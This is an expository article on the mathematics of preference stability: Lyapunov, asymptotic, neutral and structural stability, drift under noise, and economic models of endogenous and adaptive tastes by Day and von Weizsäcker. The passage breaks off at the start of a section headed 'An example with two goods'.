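# Lyapunov, asymptotic and neutral stability of an agent's preferences

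## Equilibrium, return and drift: the mathematics of stability

The stability of an agent's preferences describes what happens to them after a disturbance. Suppose a worker weighing free time against income gives free time a weight of 0.5, and a long illness raises it to 0.7. After the illness, the weight may return to 0.5, stay at 0.7, or keep rising until the worker cares about little else. Economists meet this question when they model habits, psychologists when they interview the same people years apart, and decision theorists when they ask what an agent would do if it could edit its own goals. In ordinary speech, the word "stable" is ambiguous because people use it both for a preference that returns to its earlier value and for one that stays wherever events have left it.

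Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a state changes under a fixed rule, has separate names for these outcomes. Much of the vocabulary goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician who defended a thesis on the stability of motion in 1892. Engineers adopted it widely only during the Cold War, for aerospace guidance. LibreTexts' *Notions of Stability* starts from the same three possibilities as in the worker's case: after a small push, the state returns to where it was, stays close by, or diverges.

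The theory requires a preference state, which describes the agent's preferences at one time and is treated as a point that can move, and a law of motion, which gives the next preference state from the present one. Here the preference state is a single number x, the weight on one good, measured from a reference value. The worker's old weight of 0.5 is then x = 0, and the illness moves the worker to x = 0.2. For convenience, x can take any value, though a true weight has limits. Real preferences cover many options at once, and whether they have a natural space or distance is a separate and harder question. In continuous time the law of motion is x′ = F(x), where x′ is the rate at which x changes.

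An equilibrium is a preference state that the law of motion leaves unchanged, so F(x) = 0 there. This property is weak because it doesn't determine what happens after a small disturbance. A pendulum balanced exactly upright and one hanging straight down are both in equilibrium, but a nudge makes the first fall, while the second stays near its starting position.

### Three laws side by side

The following three laws of motion each have an equilibrium at x = 0. The constant k is positive, and the numbers are for k = 0.1 and a starting displacement of 0.2.

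| Law of motion | Path from x₀ | x after 10 time units | x after 50 time units | Equilibrium at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = −kx | x₀e^(−kt) | 0.074 | 0.001 | asymptotically stable |
| x′ = 0 | x₀ | 0.2 | 0.2 | neutrally stable |
| x′ = kx | x₀e^(kt) | 0.54 | 29.7 | unstable |

With k = 0.1, the displacement x halves every 6.9 time units under x′ = −kx. The term −kx is a restoring force, which is a part of the law of motion that moves a displaced preference state back towards a reference state. Under x′ = kx, the displacement doubles every 6.9 time units instead. Starting closer to zero only delays the growth, so a displacement a hundred times smaller reaches any given size 46 time units later.

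The labels in the last column follow the standard definitions, which Karl Åström and Richard Murray give in *Dynamic Behavior*, a chapter of their control textbook. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any state starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it at all later times. Choosing δ = ε satisfies this definition for x′ = −kx and x′ = 0, but no δ works for x′ = kx, because any displacement from the equilibrium keeps growing. With k = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a state that starts one millionth away from the equilibrium passes ε after about 115 time units.

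Lyapunov stability does not require the state to return to the equilibrium. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and nearby states also converge to it. It is neutrally stable (engineers also say marginally stable) if it is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, so that a small displacement neither grows nor dies out. It is unstable if it is not Lyapunov stable.

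A neutrally stable preference may stay where a disturbance leaves it, or it may keep moving. In Åström and Murray's example, the state consists of two numbers, x and y, with x′ = y and y′ = −x. When displaced, the state circles the equilibrium at a distance equal to the size of the displacement. If x and y were the weights on two goods, each weight would repeatedly pass through its old value without settling there, and an observer who checked one weight at the right moment would report a full recovery. A similar system shows why δ and ε can differ. If x′ = 4y and y′ = −x, the circles become ellipses, and a displacement of 0.1 in y becomes a displacement of 0.2 in x before it shrinks again. To keep the state within ε of the equilibrium, δ can then be at most half of ε.

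Lyapunov, asymptotic and neutral stability all concern small displacements. How far an agent can stray and still return depends on the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to a given equilibrium. Under x′ = x − x³, the equilibria at −1 and 1 are asymptotically stable, and the unstable equilibrium at 0 is the border between their basins. An agent pushed from 1 to 0.1 returns to 1, but one pushed to −0.1 settles at −1. *Dynamic Behavior* gives a biological example, a genetic switch in which two proteins each repress the production of the other. In the simulation, the concentrations first settle with one protein dominant. A sudden change of two units in each concentration then carries the state over the border, and the other protein dominates from then on. A preference can therefore change permanently despite a strong restoring force if the push is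 large enough.

Many preferences change in steps, with a purchase, a conversation or a revision, so the law of motion is a rule xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ). An equilibrium is a fixed point of f. Its multiplier m is the slope of f at that point, the factor by which one step multiplies a small displacement. The fixed point is asymptotically stable when |m| < 1 and unstable when |m| > 1. For the rule xₙ₊₁ = mxₙ, a multiplier of 1 leaves every displacement unchanged, and a multiplier of −1 reverses its sign at every step.

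When an agent corrects its preference in discrete steps, too strong a correction can make the preference unstable, which cannot happen under x′ = −kx with k > 0. If the agent corrects a fraction c of its displacement at each step, the multiplier is m = 1 − c. With c = 0.5, the displacement halves each time. With c = 1.5, the agent overshoots the reference, but each overshoot is half the size of the last, so the preference still converges. With c = 2.5, the multiplier is −1.5, and the preference swings further from the reference each time, even though every correction points towards it.

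### Attraction without stability

Attraction, the property that nearby states end up at the equilibrium, does not guarantee asymptotic stability. The University of Pisa lecture notes *Stability* contain the standard counterexample, a flow in the plane whose essential part takes place on a circle. The state is an angle θ that changes at the rate θ′ = 1 − cos θ. This rate is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so θ = 0 is the only equilibrium, and every other state moves round the circle in the same direction and converges to it.

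If the state is displaced slightly in the direction of motion, to θ = 0.1, it cannot move back. It moves slowly forward, reaches the far side of the circle after about 20 time units, and then returns toward the equilibrium from the other side. Starting from θ = 0.01, it takes about 200 time units to reach the far side. However small the displacement, the state eventually gets as far from the equilibrium as the circle permits. The equilibrium is therefore not Lyapunov stable, even though it attracts every state.

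On a line, a state that follows a law x′ = F(x) cannot move away from an equilibrium and later return to it, because it would have to move inwards through points where F moves it outwards. A preference state can do this if it has two or more dimensions or lies on a circle. An agent that is certain to recover its old values may therefore pass through every other value first, and it will act on those values in the meantime.

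### Lyapunov's direct method

The three laws in the table are easy to analyze because we can write down their solutions, which we can't do for most laws. Lyapunov's direct method tests stability without a solution. It uses a quantity V, called a Lyapunov function, that is lowest at the equilibrium and never rises along the system's path. For a pendulum with friction, V can be its energy, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. We can establish this without calculating the pendulum's motion.

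For a preference state x the natural candidate is V = x², the squared displacement. Its rate of change along the path is V′ = 2x·x′. Under x′ = −kx this gives V′ = −2kx², which is negative everywhere except at zero, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Under x′ = 0 it gives V′ = 0. V never rises, which is enough for Lyapunov stability, but it never falls either, so the method gives no return. Under x′ = kx the result is V′ = 2kx², and V grows. (In general a candidate that fails proves nothing, since another might succeed; here the solution already settles the matter.)

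The proof in *Stability* shows how to choose δ. Let m be the lowest value of V on the surface of a ball of radius ε around the equilibrium. V is below m at the equilibrium, so by continuity it is also below m throughout a smaller ball around it, of some radius δ. Since V cannot rise along a path, a path that starts in the smaller ball can never reach the surface of the larger one, where V is at least m.

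Åström and Murray apply the method to x′ = 2/(1 + x) − x. This could describe a taste that fades in proportion to its strength while experience replenishes it, adding less the stronger it already is. The equilibrium is at x = 1. If z is the distance from it and V = z²/2, the rate of change of V is −z²(z + 3)/(z + 2), which is negative for every z between −2 and 2 except zero. The equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable, and its basin contains at least the states between −1 and 3. The true basin is larger, since any start above −1 leads to 1. Estimates of this kind are conservative. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, the companion page to the chapter, lists among its corrections that global stability needs additional conditions. The usual one is that V should grow without limit in every direction.

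### Linearisation and its blind spot

A quicker test replaces the curve F with its tangent at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the displacement z then approximately follows z′ = λz, where λ is the slope of F at that point. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if λ is negative and unstable if λ is positive. For the fading taste above, λ is −1.5, so the displacement from x = 1 behaves like x in x′ = −kx with k = 1.5. When the preference state consists of several numbers, the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes replace λ. A real eigenvalue is the growth rate of displacements in some direction. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part is the growth rate and its imaginary part describes rotation. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if all the real parts are negative and unstable if any is positive.

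A zero leaves the test undecided. Consider x′ = −x³, x′ = x³, x′ = x² and x′ = 0. All four have slope zero at x = 0, so the linear test sees the same thing each time, and yet they have little in common:

- Under x′ = −x³ the state returns, but slowly, and more slowly the nearer it gets. A displacement of 0.2 takes 37.5 time units to halve and another 150 to halve again.
- Under x′ = x³ the same displacement becomes infinite after 12.5 time units.
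- Under x′ = x² negative displacements return and positive ones run away, so the equilibrium is unstable, though an experimenter who only ever pushed downwards would never find out.
- Under x′ = 0 nothing moves.

The terms that linearisation drops decide the outcome, and they can favour the agent. In an example from *Stability*, the law is x′ = y and y′ = −x − x³ − y³. Its linear part is the circling motion described earlier, whose eigenvalues have zero real parts. Let V = 2x² + x⁴ + 2y². Its rate of change is −4y⁴, which is negative except when y = 0. When y = 0, y′ is −x − x³, which is nonzero unless x is also zero, so the state can stay on the line y = 0 only at the origin. It must therefore converge to the origin. LaSalle's invariance principle generalises this argument, which shows that the origin is asymptotically stable even though the linear part suggested neutral stability.

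A zero eigenvalue does not guarantee neutral stability, even in a linear system. Let x be a weight and v the rate at which it changes, with x′ = v and v′ = 0. Both eigenvalues are zero, but any push that makes v nonzero, however small, makes x change at a constant rate forever.

### A line of equilibria

Under x′ = 0, every value of x is an equilibrium. Systems with a line of equilibria are common enough to have their own theory, and Bhat and Bernstein (2003) extended it from linear to nonlinear laws in *Nontangency-Based Lyapunov Tests for Convergence and Stability in Systems Having a Continuum*. No equilibrium on such a line can be asymptotically stable, because other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to it, and a state displaced onto one of them stays there. Haddad, Lee and Bhat (2022) add that such an equilibrium cannot be finite-time stable either, where finite-time stability means that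 nearby states reach the equilibrium exactly and within a finite time.

Bhat and Bernstein explain the alternatives with a particle that moves along a straight track. With a spring and no friction, the particle oscillates forever about a single equilibrium, which is neutral stability. With a spring and friction, it comes to rest at that equilibrium, which is then asymptotically stable. With friction and no spring, it still comes to rest, but this can be anywhere on the track, depending on its starting position and speed.

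A particle subject only to friction is a useful picture of a stubborn preference. Let x′ = v and v′ = −cv, where x is the preference's position, v is its velocity and c is the strength of the friction. A push that gives the preference a speed v₀ moves it by v₀/c in total. With v₀ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, it ends 0.2 away from where it was. Doubling c halves the shift, but no value of c reverses it, because friction resists displacement without undoing it. From outside, this resistance can look like a restoring force while somebody is pushing, but only a restoring force brings the preference back after the pushing stops.

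The equilibria of the friction-only particle are semistable. An equilibrium is semistable if it is Lyapunov stable and every state that starts near it converges to a Lyapunov stable equilibrium, possibly a different one. (Some introductory texts use the same word differently, for the one-sided behaviour of x′ = x².) Asymptotic stability implies semistability, which in turn implies Lyapunov stability. The equilibria of x′ = 0 are trivially semistable, because every state is already an equilibrium. The circling preference is not semistable, because it never converges to an equilibrium.

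A system can return in one respect and stay displaced in another. In Bhat and Bernstein's example, a gust disturbs an aircraft in level flight. The tail fin brings the nose back into line with the direction of travel, but the aircraft now flies on a slightly different heading, and nothing returns it to the original one. *Composite Lyapunov Criteria for Stability and Convergence with Applications to Optimization Dynamics* (2025) describes the corresponding property of the whole set of equilibria as pointwise asymptotic stability, meaning that every point of the set is Lyapunov stable and paths that start near the set converge to one of its points.

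Two linked tastes can settle at a new equilibrium after a disturbance instead of returning to the old one. Let x and y be the weights on two goods that an agent tends to enjoy together, and let each move towards the other: x′ = k(y − x) and y′ = k(x − y). Any state with x = y is an equilibrium. The sum x + y never changes, because whatever one weight gains the other loses, while the difference shrinks at the rate 2k. If both weights start at 0 and x is pushed up to 0.2, both settle at 0.1. No force pulls x back to zero, but somebody who watched only x would see half of the displacement disappear and might conclude that a weak force was still pulling it there. Lanari, in lectures on control at Sapienza University in Rome, sketches a linear system with a similar outcome, where the state ends away from the origin at an equilibrium with equal coordinates.

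A state can approach a set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. Bhat and Bernstein construct a system in the plane whose equilibria are the origin and a circle around it. Every path that starts elsewhere approaches the circle, and its speed falls to zero. For some values of the constants, however, its speed around the circle falls so gradually that it keeps circling forever, and every equilibrium on the circle is unstable. So even if measurements show a preference changing more and more slowly, it may not be settling.

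### Drift and mean reversion under noise

So far we have considered a single disturbance to the agent's preferences, but real preferences are constantly subject to small ones. The usual model adds a random shock to the law of motion in every short interval dt. Each shock has mean zero and variance σ²dt and is independent of all earlier shocks. The result is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process if the restoring force −kx is present, and the Wiener process, or Brownian motion, if it is absent.

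We now consider S, the variance of x across many agents who start from the same point, or across many runs of the same agent. Shocks add to S at the rate σ², and the restoring force reduces it at the rate 2kS, so S′ = σ² − 2kS. S stops growing at σ²/(2k), where the two rates balance. If k = 0, nothing reduces the variance, and S = σ²t grows without limit.

If k = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the long-run variance with the force is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, a standard deviation of about 0.22. Without the force, the variance after 100 time units is 0.01 × 100 = 1, a standard deviation of 1.0.

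| Time units since the start | Standard deviation with k = 0.1 | Standard deviation with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 10 |

The top row of the table shows that after one time unit the two laws differ by about five per cent in spread. Few surveys or experiments could detect that difference, so a study that ends there cannot tell mean reversion from drift. Telling them apart requires a longer study, but how long depends on 1/k, the quantity the study is meant to estimate.

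Noise also changes what "stable" can mean. If shocks of this kind never stop, a run of them will eventually carry the state past any tolerance ε, even with a restoring force, so the ε-δ definition fails for both laws. We can still describe stability by the distribution of x, which settles to a fixed shape when k is positive and keeps widening when k is zero. Neutral stability limits the effect of a single push to the size of that push, but it does not limit the accumulated effect of many pushes.

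The return of an old preference is also weak evidence. A Brownian path on a line is certain to cross its starting value again purely by chance, although the average wait is infinite. A true weight is confined between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep spreading indefinitely. If it bounces off these limits and has no restoring force, it eventually becomes equally likely to be anywhere in the range, regardless of where it started.

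### Small changes in the law itself

All the definitions so far concern disturbances to the state under a fixed law of motion. A law of motion is structurally stable if small changes to the law leave the qualitative behaviour unchanged. Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced this idea in 1937 under the name "rough systems", because in practice nobody knows a law of motion exactly. Pugh and Peixoto (2008) define it formally in *Structural stability*. Two laws count as close when both their values and their slopes are close. A law is structurally stable if, for every law close enough to it, some continuous and reversible relabelling of the states turns the paths of one into the paths of the other.

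Under the law x′ = −kx with k = 0.1, x returns to the equilibrium at 0 from any starting value. Adding a constant push of 0.01 moves the equilibrium to 0.1, but x still returns to it from any starting value. The same holds for any bounded extra term whose slope stays below 0.1 in size, though the equilibrium may move by a different amount. The total still slopes downwards everywhere and, because the extra term is bounded, crosses zero exactly once.

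A small added term removes the neutral stability of the law x′ = 0. Adding −0.001x makes every displaced preference return, with a half-life of 693 time units. Adding 0.001x makes every displacement grow, and adding a constant 0.001 makes the state rise steadily, with no equilibrium. From a start of 0.2, the three laws give 0.198, 0.202 and 0.210 after 10 time units, and an observer could easily record "no change" in each case. After 5,000 time units they give about 0.001, 30 and 5.2. The small added term determines the long-run outcome because the law has no other term to counteract it.

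Lyapunov stability and structural stability are independent. Under x′ = 0, every state is Lyapunov stable, but the law is structurally fragile. Under x′ = kx with k > 0, the equilibrium is unstable, but the law is structurally stable because a slightly different law still has one equilibrium, and all other states move away from it. A prediction that a preference will run away can therefore hold even if the assumed law is slightly wrong.

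Peixoto's theorem establishes how special the fragile case is for flows on closed surfaces, and *The One-Dimensional Version of Peixoto's Structural Stability Theorem* (2023), by Rahman and Blackmore, proves the analogues in one dimension with little more than calculus. On a circle, a smooth law is structurally stable exactly when its slope is nonzero at every equilibrium, and every other law has structurally stable laws arbitrarily close to it. (Above two dimensions, some laws have no structurally stable laws nearby.) An arbitrarily small change can therefore destroy exact neutrality, unless some feature of the system rules that change out. The aircraft has such a feature, because the air is alike in all directions and no force on the aircraft depends on its compass heading. The two linked tastes also have one, because one weight gains whatever the other loses. Anyone who claims that a preference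 will stay wherever events put it needs to identify such a feature or say how long the claim is meant to hold.

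## A consumer whose tastes follow past consumption

Someone who drinks coffee every day for a year may end up wanting it more, while someone who eats the same lunch every day may end up wanting it less. Economists call such tastes endogenous because the agent's own choices help form them. In 1986 the economist Richard Day, in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, modelled them with a single number, the preference state. In this model, a displaced taste returns to where it was, stays displaced, moves to an extreme or never settles, depending on the law of motion and the consumer's income.

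The consumer has an income m in each period and spends it all on two goods, buying a quantity x of the first at price p and a quantity y of the second at price q. The preference state is a number a between 0 and 1, and the utility function is the Cobb–Douglas function x^a·y^(1−a). A consumer who maximises it spends the share a of income on the first good whatever the prices, so x = am/p and y = (1 − a)m/q. Purchases in one period set the value of a for the next. The consumer knows the current value of a but not the rule by which it changes.

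### A taste that feeds on itself

Under Day's first law, a(t+1) = αx(t), with a ceiling of 1. The constant α measures how strongly consumption affects the next period's taste. Since x(t) = a(t)m/p, a changes by a factor of g = αm/p each period until it reaches the ceiling.

Suppose that g = 1.1 and a starts at 0.5. The taste grows to 0.55, then 0.605, and in the eighth period it reaches 1, where the consumer spends everything on x. If an illness later cuts a back to 0.5, the taste takes another eight periods to return to exactly 1. The equilibrium at 1 is asymptotically stable, and its basin of attraction contains every a above 0. A second equilibrium, at a = 0, is unstable. A consumer who has never bought x has no taste for it, but even the smallest purchase makes the taste start growing toward 1.

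With g = 0.9 the only equilibrium is a = 0, and it is asymptotically stable. A taste of 0.5 shrinks to 0.22 after eight periods and to 0.003 after fifty. (Day has consumption of x reach zero at a finite date, but repeated multiplication by 0.9 only brings it closer to zero.)

When g is exactly 1, every value of a is a neutrally stable equilibrium. (Day's formula for this case sets x to zero, which must be a slip, since a multiplier of 1 leaves x at its starting value.) If such a consumer has 10 per cent more income for three periods, the taste rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and stays there permanently after income falls back.

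This neutrality requires αm to equal p exactly, and nothing in the model makes them equal. A permanent pay rise of one per cent makes g = 1.01, and the consumer who started at 0.5 spends everything on x after 70 periods. A permanent pay cut of one per cent instead halves the taste every 69 periods. The law at g = 1 is therefore structurally fragile in the same way as x′ = 0. On either side of g = 1, a temporary shock to the taste only changes how long the consumer takes to reach the extreme, unless it reduces the taste to zero.

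Day concludes that people with incomes above p/α form the habit while poorer people lose the taste. Ysander (1986) doubted this in *Comment on Day* because it assumes that α is the same at every income. The conclusion depends on that assumption, because if the taste followed the share of income spent on x instead of the quantity bought, income would cancel out of the multiplier, and rich and poor would behave alike.

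### A taste that reverses

In the second law, both prices are now 1, so y = m − x, and the law is a(t+1) = αx(t)(m − x(t)). Consuming more x strengthens the next period's taste for it until x is half of income, and weakens it after that. Day calls this preference reversal.

Let z = x/m, the share of income that goes to x. With a price of 1, this share is the taste a itself. Substituting x = mz gives

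z(t+1) = r·z(t)·(1 − z(t)), where r = αm².

This is the logistic map, which biologists use as a simple model of insect populations. It keeps z between 0 and 1 as long as r is at most 4. An equilibrium must satisfy z = rz(1 − z), so either z = 0 or z = 1 − 1/r. The slope of the right-hand side is r(1 − 2z), so the multiplier at z = 1 − 1/r is 2 − r. That equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable when r is between 1 and 3.

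The table follows four consumers who all start with a taste of 0.4 and differ only in r.

| | r = 1.8 | r = 2.8 | r = 3.2 | r = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium 1 − 1/r | 0.444 | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.744 |
| Multiplier 2 − r | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Taste in period 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Period 1 | 0.432 | 0.672 | 0.768 | 0.936 |
| Period 2 | 0.442 | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.234 |
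| Period 3 | 0.444 | 0.662 | 0.784 | 0.698 |
| Period 4 | 0.444 | 0.627 | 0.541 | 0.822 |
| Period 5 | 0.444 | 0.655 | 0.795 | 0.571 |
| Period 6 | 0.444 | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.955 |
| Period 7 | 0.444 | 0.651 | 0.798 | 0.167 |
| Period 8 | 0.444 | 0.636 | 0.515 | 0.543 |

At r = 1.8 the taste goes straight to its equilibrium. At r = 2.8 it overshoots every time, but by less and less. At r = 3.2 the corrections are too strong for the taste to settle, and it approaches a cycle between 0.513 and 0.799.

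The cycle at r = 3.2 is itself stable. A small displacement from it shrinks to about a sixth of its size every two periods, so the consumer returns to the old pattern. A larger shock can permanently change the timing. If a shock lifts the taste from 0.513 to 0.75, the consumer returns to the same two values but has the high one in the periods when the low one was due.

At r = 3.9 the path shows no pattern. If a second consumer starts at 0.401 instead of 0.400, by period 8 the second consumer's taste is 0.444 and the first's is 0.543, so the gap has grown about a hundredfold. Li and Yorke (1975), in *Period Three Implies Chaos*, iterated the same equation at r = 3.9 from a start of 0.5 and got twenty values without a repeat. The second and tenth values were 0.975 and 0.973, so someone who stopped there could easily have reported an eight-period cycle.

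Li and Yorke also proved that any continuous law on an interval has cycles of every length if some state rises for two steps running and then falls to its starting level or below. Such a law also has an uncountable set of starting states whose paths never approach any cycle. The consumer at r = 3.9 meets the condition because the taste rises from 0.167 in period 7 to 0.543 and then 0.968, before dropping to 0.122. Benhabib and Day (1981), in *Rational choice and erratic behaviour*, used this theorem to show that a consumer who chooses rationally in every period can still produce cycles of any length and completely erratic choices.

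The theorem does not show that erratic paths are typical, because an uncountable set can still be negligibly small. At r = 3.84 erratic paths exist, yet almost every starting taste leads to a cycle of three. *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (May, 1976) describes such windows of r values and adds that most are extremely narrow. A consumer whose r lies in one of these windows could take so long to settle into the cycle that, in practice, a random process would describe the choices just as well.

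The ranges of r in Day's paper need some correction. May sets out the standard result that the taste converges from every start between 0 and 1 whenever r is between 1 and 3. Day gives this habit-forming range as 1 < αm² < 2, which covers only the consumers who return without overshooting. Day (1982), in *Dynamical Systems Theory and Complicated Economic Behavior*, had given the wider range for the same equation. Between 3 and 3.57 the taste settles into a cycle of two periods, then four, then eight and so on as r rises. May places the start of the chaotic region at 3.5700. The first cycle of odd length appears only at 3.6786, and cycles of every length exist only from 3.8284, so Day's figure of about 3.57 is too low for his claim that cycles of any order can appear.

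Because r depends on the square of income, modest pay rises can take a consumer through this whole range of behaviour. Starting from r = 1.8, an income a third higher gives r = 3.2, and one 47 per cent higher gives r = 3.9. Day summarises the result by saying that the poor repeat themselves, the middle class vary predictably and the rich are unpredictable. Ysander's objection applies here too, since the conclusion again assumes that α doesn't change with income.

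Day also applies preference reversal to alcohol, using an exponential rule instead of the quadratic one. Drinking strengthens the taste until a binge reverses it, a fairly sober period follows, and the taste slowly builds up again. Abstinence is an unstable equilibrium, so a single drink is enough to restart the binges. Day thinks this roughly matches clinical views of alcoholism, but he does not fit the model to data. The match provides little support for the rule, because the rule can produce almost any sequence of choices.

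Slower adaptation can restore stability. Suppose the consumer keeps a fraction h of the old taste each period and takes the rest from the new law. The equilibrium does not move, but the multiplier becomes h + (1 − h)(2 − r). At r = 3.9, any h above 0.31 makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable. *Veblen effects and broken windows in an environmental OLG model* (2025) contains a similar result for a richer system, in which preferences for a clean environment change together with the environment itself and people also consume for status. In its simulations, stability returns once inertia in these preferences reaches about 0.6 on a scale where 1 means that they never change. Inertia helps in these models by shrinking steps that would otherwise overshoot the equilibrium by too much, although it adds no pull towards the equilibrium itself.

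### Stable tastes, unstable market

So far prices have been constant. Day's most surprising result is for the case where tastes and prices both adjust, each by a process that is stable on its own.

Two groups of consumers trade. In each period the first group receives one unit of x and the second group one unit of y, and the price of y is fixed at 1. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two groups' tastes for x. The first group offers 1 − a₁ units of x for sale, and the second wants to buy a₂/p units. A dealer with a large inventory covers any gap between the two and then moves the price in proportion to it:

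p(t+1) = p(t) + s·(a₂/p(t) − (1 − a₁)),

where s is the speed of adjustment. The equilibrium price is a₂/(1 − a₁), and its multiplier is 1 − s(1 − a₁)²/a₂.

When s = 3 and both tastes stay at 0.5, the equilibrium price is 1 and the multiplier is −0.5, so the price converges. From 1.10 it goes to 0.96, then 1.02, then 0.99.

The tastes can move as well, and Day (1985) writes out the two laws in the working-paper version of *Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*. Each group gradually loses its taste for the good it owns, so a₁ shrinks towards 0 and a₂ grows towards 1. If each group's taste for its own good falls by 10 per cent a period, the equilibrium price stays at exactly 1, but the multiplier moves from −0.5 towards −2 and passes −1 in the fourth period. Once the tastes have settled, a price of 1.10 is followed by 0.83, 1.45, 0.52 and 3.32. The swings grow because both groups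 now bring everything they own to market, so a given error in the price creates a larger gap between supply and demand, and the dealer overcorrects.

Uchiyama (2023), in *Odd period cycles and ergodic properties in price dynamics for an exchange economy*, studies the same price rule with fixed tastes and finds exactly when it produces cycles of odd length, which imply chaos. With endowments of one unit, these cycles exist when s(1 − a₁)²/a₂ is above 25/9 (about 2.78) and below 4, the point at which prices could turn negative. In the example this quantity rises from 1.5 to 3, so the change in tastes is enough to move the market from convergence to chaos. Uchiyama also computes the long-run average price and finds that it changes quite smoothly with the speed of adjustment, so a forecaster could still predict the average.

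In this example the tastes converge, and they affect the price without being affected by it. Only prices and the quantities people buy are unstable. Someone who inferred preferences from purchases would see the second group's demand for x swing wildly and might conclude that its tastes were unstable, when they had almost stopped changing. The same drift in tastes can also stabilise a price that is unstable at first, as it does with s = 1.5, a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.5.

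Ysander found this example the most instructive in the paper and suggested taxes as a third adjustment that could destabilise the other two. But he wanted evidence that such mechanisms are probable, not just possible. Total demand in real economies looks fairly steady, and he thought this steadiness might be what really needs explaining.

### Variety and long-run tastes

Most earlier economists who studied endogenous tastes had hoped to show that these tastes settle. If they do, an analyst can ignore the adjustment and work with long-run demand, which is what consumers buy once their tastes have stopped changing. According to Day's review, W. M. Gorman showed in 1967 that long-run demand comes from maximising some utility function only under stringent conditions. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, found the exact condition for linear habits and demand systems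 in which spending on each good rises linearly with income. In that case, a long-run utility function exists if and only if short-run demand comes from an additive utility function, which is a sum of separate terms for each good.

Day considered Peter Hammond's 1976 work the more or less definitive treatment of stable long-run choice. Together with related work, it showed that stability is closely associated with acyclic choice, meaning that at fixed prices and income the consumer does not return to an option once rejected. The consumer at r = 3.2 returns to a rejected option in every cycle.

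Day thought that people violate this condition all the time. They look for novelty, or at least variety, so persistently that he was ready to reject outright the hypotheses that long-run utility functions exist, that long-run demand is stable and that preferences are acyclic.

This conclusion is too hasty, because varied choices can come from a taste that never changes. In Day's own example, a consumer who can afford either of two holidays enjoys skiing more after a beach holiday and the beach more after skiing. The choices alternate for ever, but the rule that ranks each holiday given the last one stays fixed. The preference state therefore cycles if it is defined as today's ranking of the two holidays, but is at an equilibrium if it is defined as the whole rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's model of cumulative utility similarly produces both habit and boredom from fixed parameters. Each use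 makes a product more attractive to the consumer if its parameter is positive and less attractive if it is negative. Ysander adds that people may have constant preferences over activities but buy different goods for them as costs change.

Long-run tastes may settle even in people who rarely buy the same thing twice. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) assumes that people come to prefer what they already have, and derives from this that improvement is acyclic, meaning that a series of changes, each preferred at the time it is made, never leads back to its starting point. Hayashi (2025) regards fixed tastes as a good description of everyday adult life and holds that tastes change mostly in the formative stages before it.

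Several econometric studies available to Day had found that past consumption helps to explain present consumption, but he conceded that none was well suited to testing for convergence. Even the claim that consumption changes tastes is hard to establish from choices alone. People who bought x last year may buy it again because buying it changed their tastes, or because they liked it all along. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) develops a continuous-time theory that allows for both explanations. It proves that tastes that respond to past choices can generate patterns of choice that tastes that evolve independently of those choices cannot, so suitable data could in principle distinguish the two.

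### A consumer who looks ahead

Under both of Day's laws, the consumer ignores how today's purchase affects tomorrow's taste. Under the first law with g above 1, the consumer moves step by step to spending everything on one good, and each step looks like an improvement at the time. One might expect foresight to prevent both this behaviour and the cycles.

In the holiday example, Day gives the consumer perfect knowledge of how each holiday changes the appeal of the next, and an endless future to plan for. The best plan is still to alternate, and the consumer never has a reason to revise it. A cycle in choices therefore does not prove that a consumer is short-sighted.

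Under preference reversal, foresight is difficult for a different reason. At r = 3.9, a tiny error in the consumer's knowledge of the present taste grows so fast that a detailed plan for the twentieth period is worthless. Day concludes that people can plan strategically only for a few important choices whose effects on their tastes are strong and fairly easy to learn, and otherwise do the best they can according to their present tastes. The potential addict is at a disadvantage because avoiding the addiction depends on foreseeing how the taste will grow.

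The model also cannot determine which taste a consumer with foresight would choose to have, because the utility function ranks bundles of goods for a given a but does not rank the values of a themselves. Hayashi supplies such a ranking with layers of meta-preferences (preferences about what to prefer), and his agent invests in forming its own tastes and patience. Whether a displaced taste returns then depends partly on whether the agent wants it back.

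## A person who resists change and then adapts to it

Someone who lives in Berlin may refuse to move to Paris but, after an employer sends them there for ten years, refuse to move back. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker calls such preferences adaptive. He wanted to know how economists can judge whether people are better off when their preferences, the standard for that judgment, change with their circumstances. His answer is also a result about stability, because it limits how a displaced preference can change.

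His model has a basket x, which lists the quantities of goods a person consumes, and a preference state q, which is the person's ranking of all baskets. If x stays constant, q converges to ρ(x), the preferences that x induces. In the simplest version, which he calls the classroom model, this takes one period, so q(t) = ρ(x(t−1)). In the continuous-time version, q moves gradually towards ρ(x).

Preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets x and y, a person who prefers y to x under ρ(x) also prefers y to x under ρ(y), and the same holds for "prefers or is indifferent". A person who wants to exchange x for y while used to x then doesn't regret the exchange after getting used to y. Fixed preferences meet this condition trivially. A person who prefers Berlin when used to Berlin and Paris when used to Paris also meets it. Von Weizsäcker also speaks of preference conservatism, because such people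 resist leaving the status quo and, once something has moved them, resist leaving the new one.

The definition excludes the opposite pattern, in which people want whatever they don't have. Von Weizsäcker's example is a man who sells his piano for €500 and then misses it so much that he pays €700 for a similar one. If somebody then gives him €200, he is back where he started, although he welcomed every step.

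### An example with two goods

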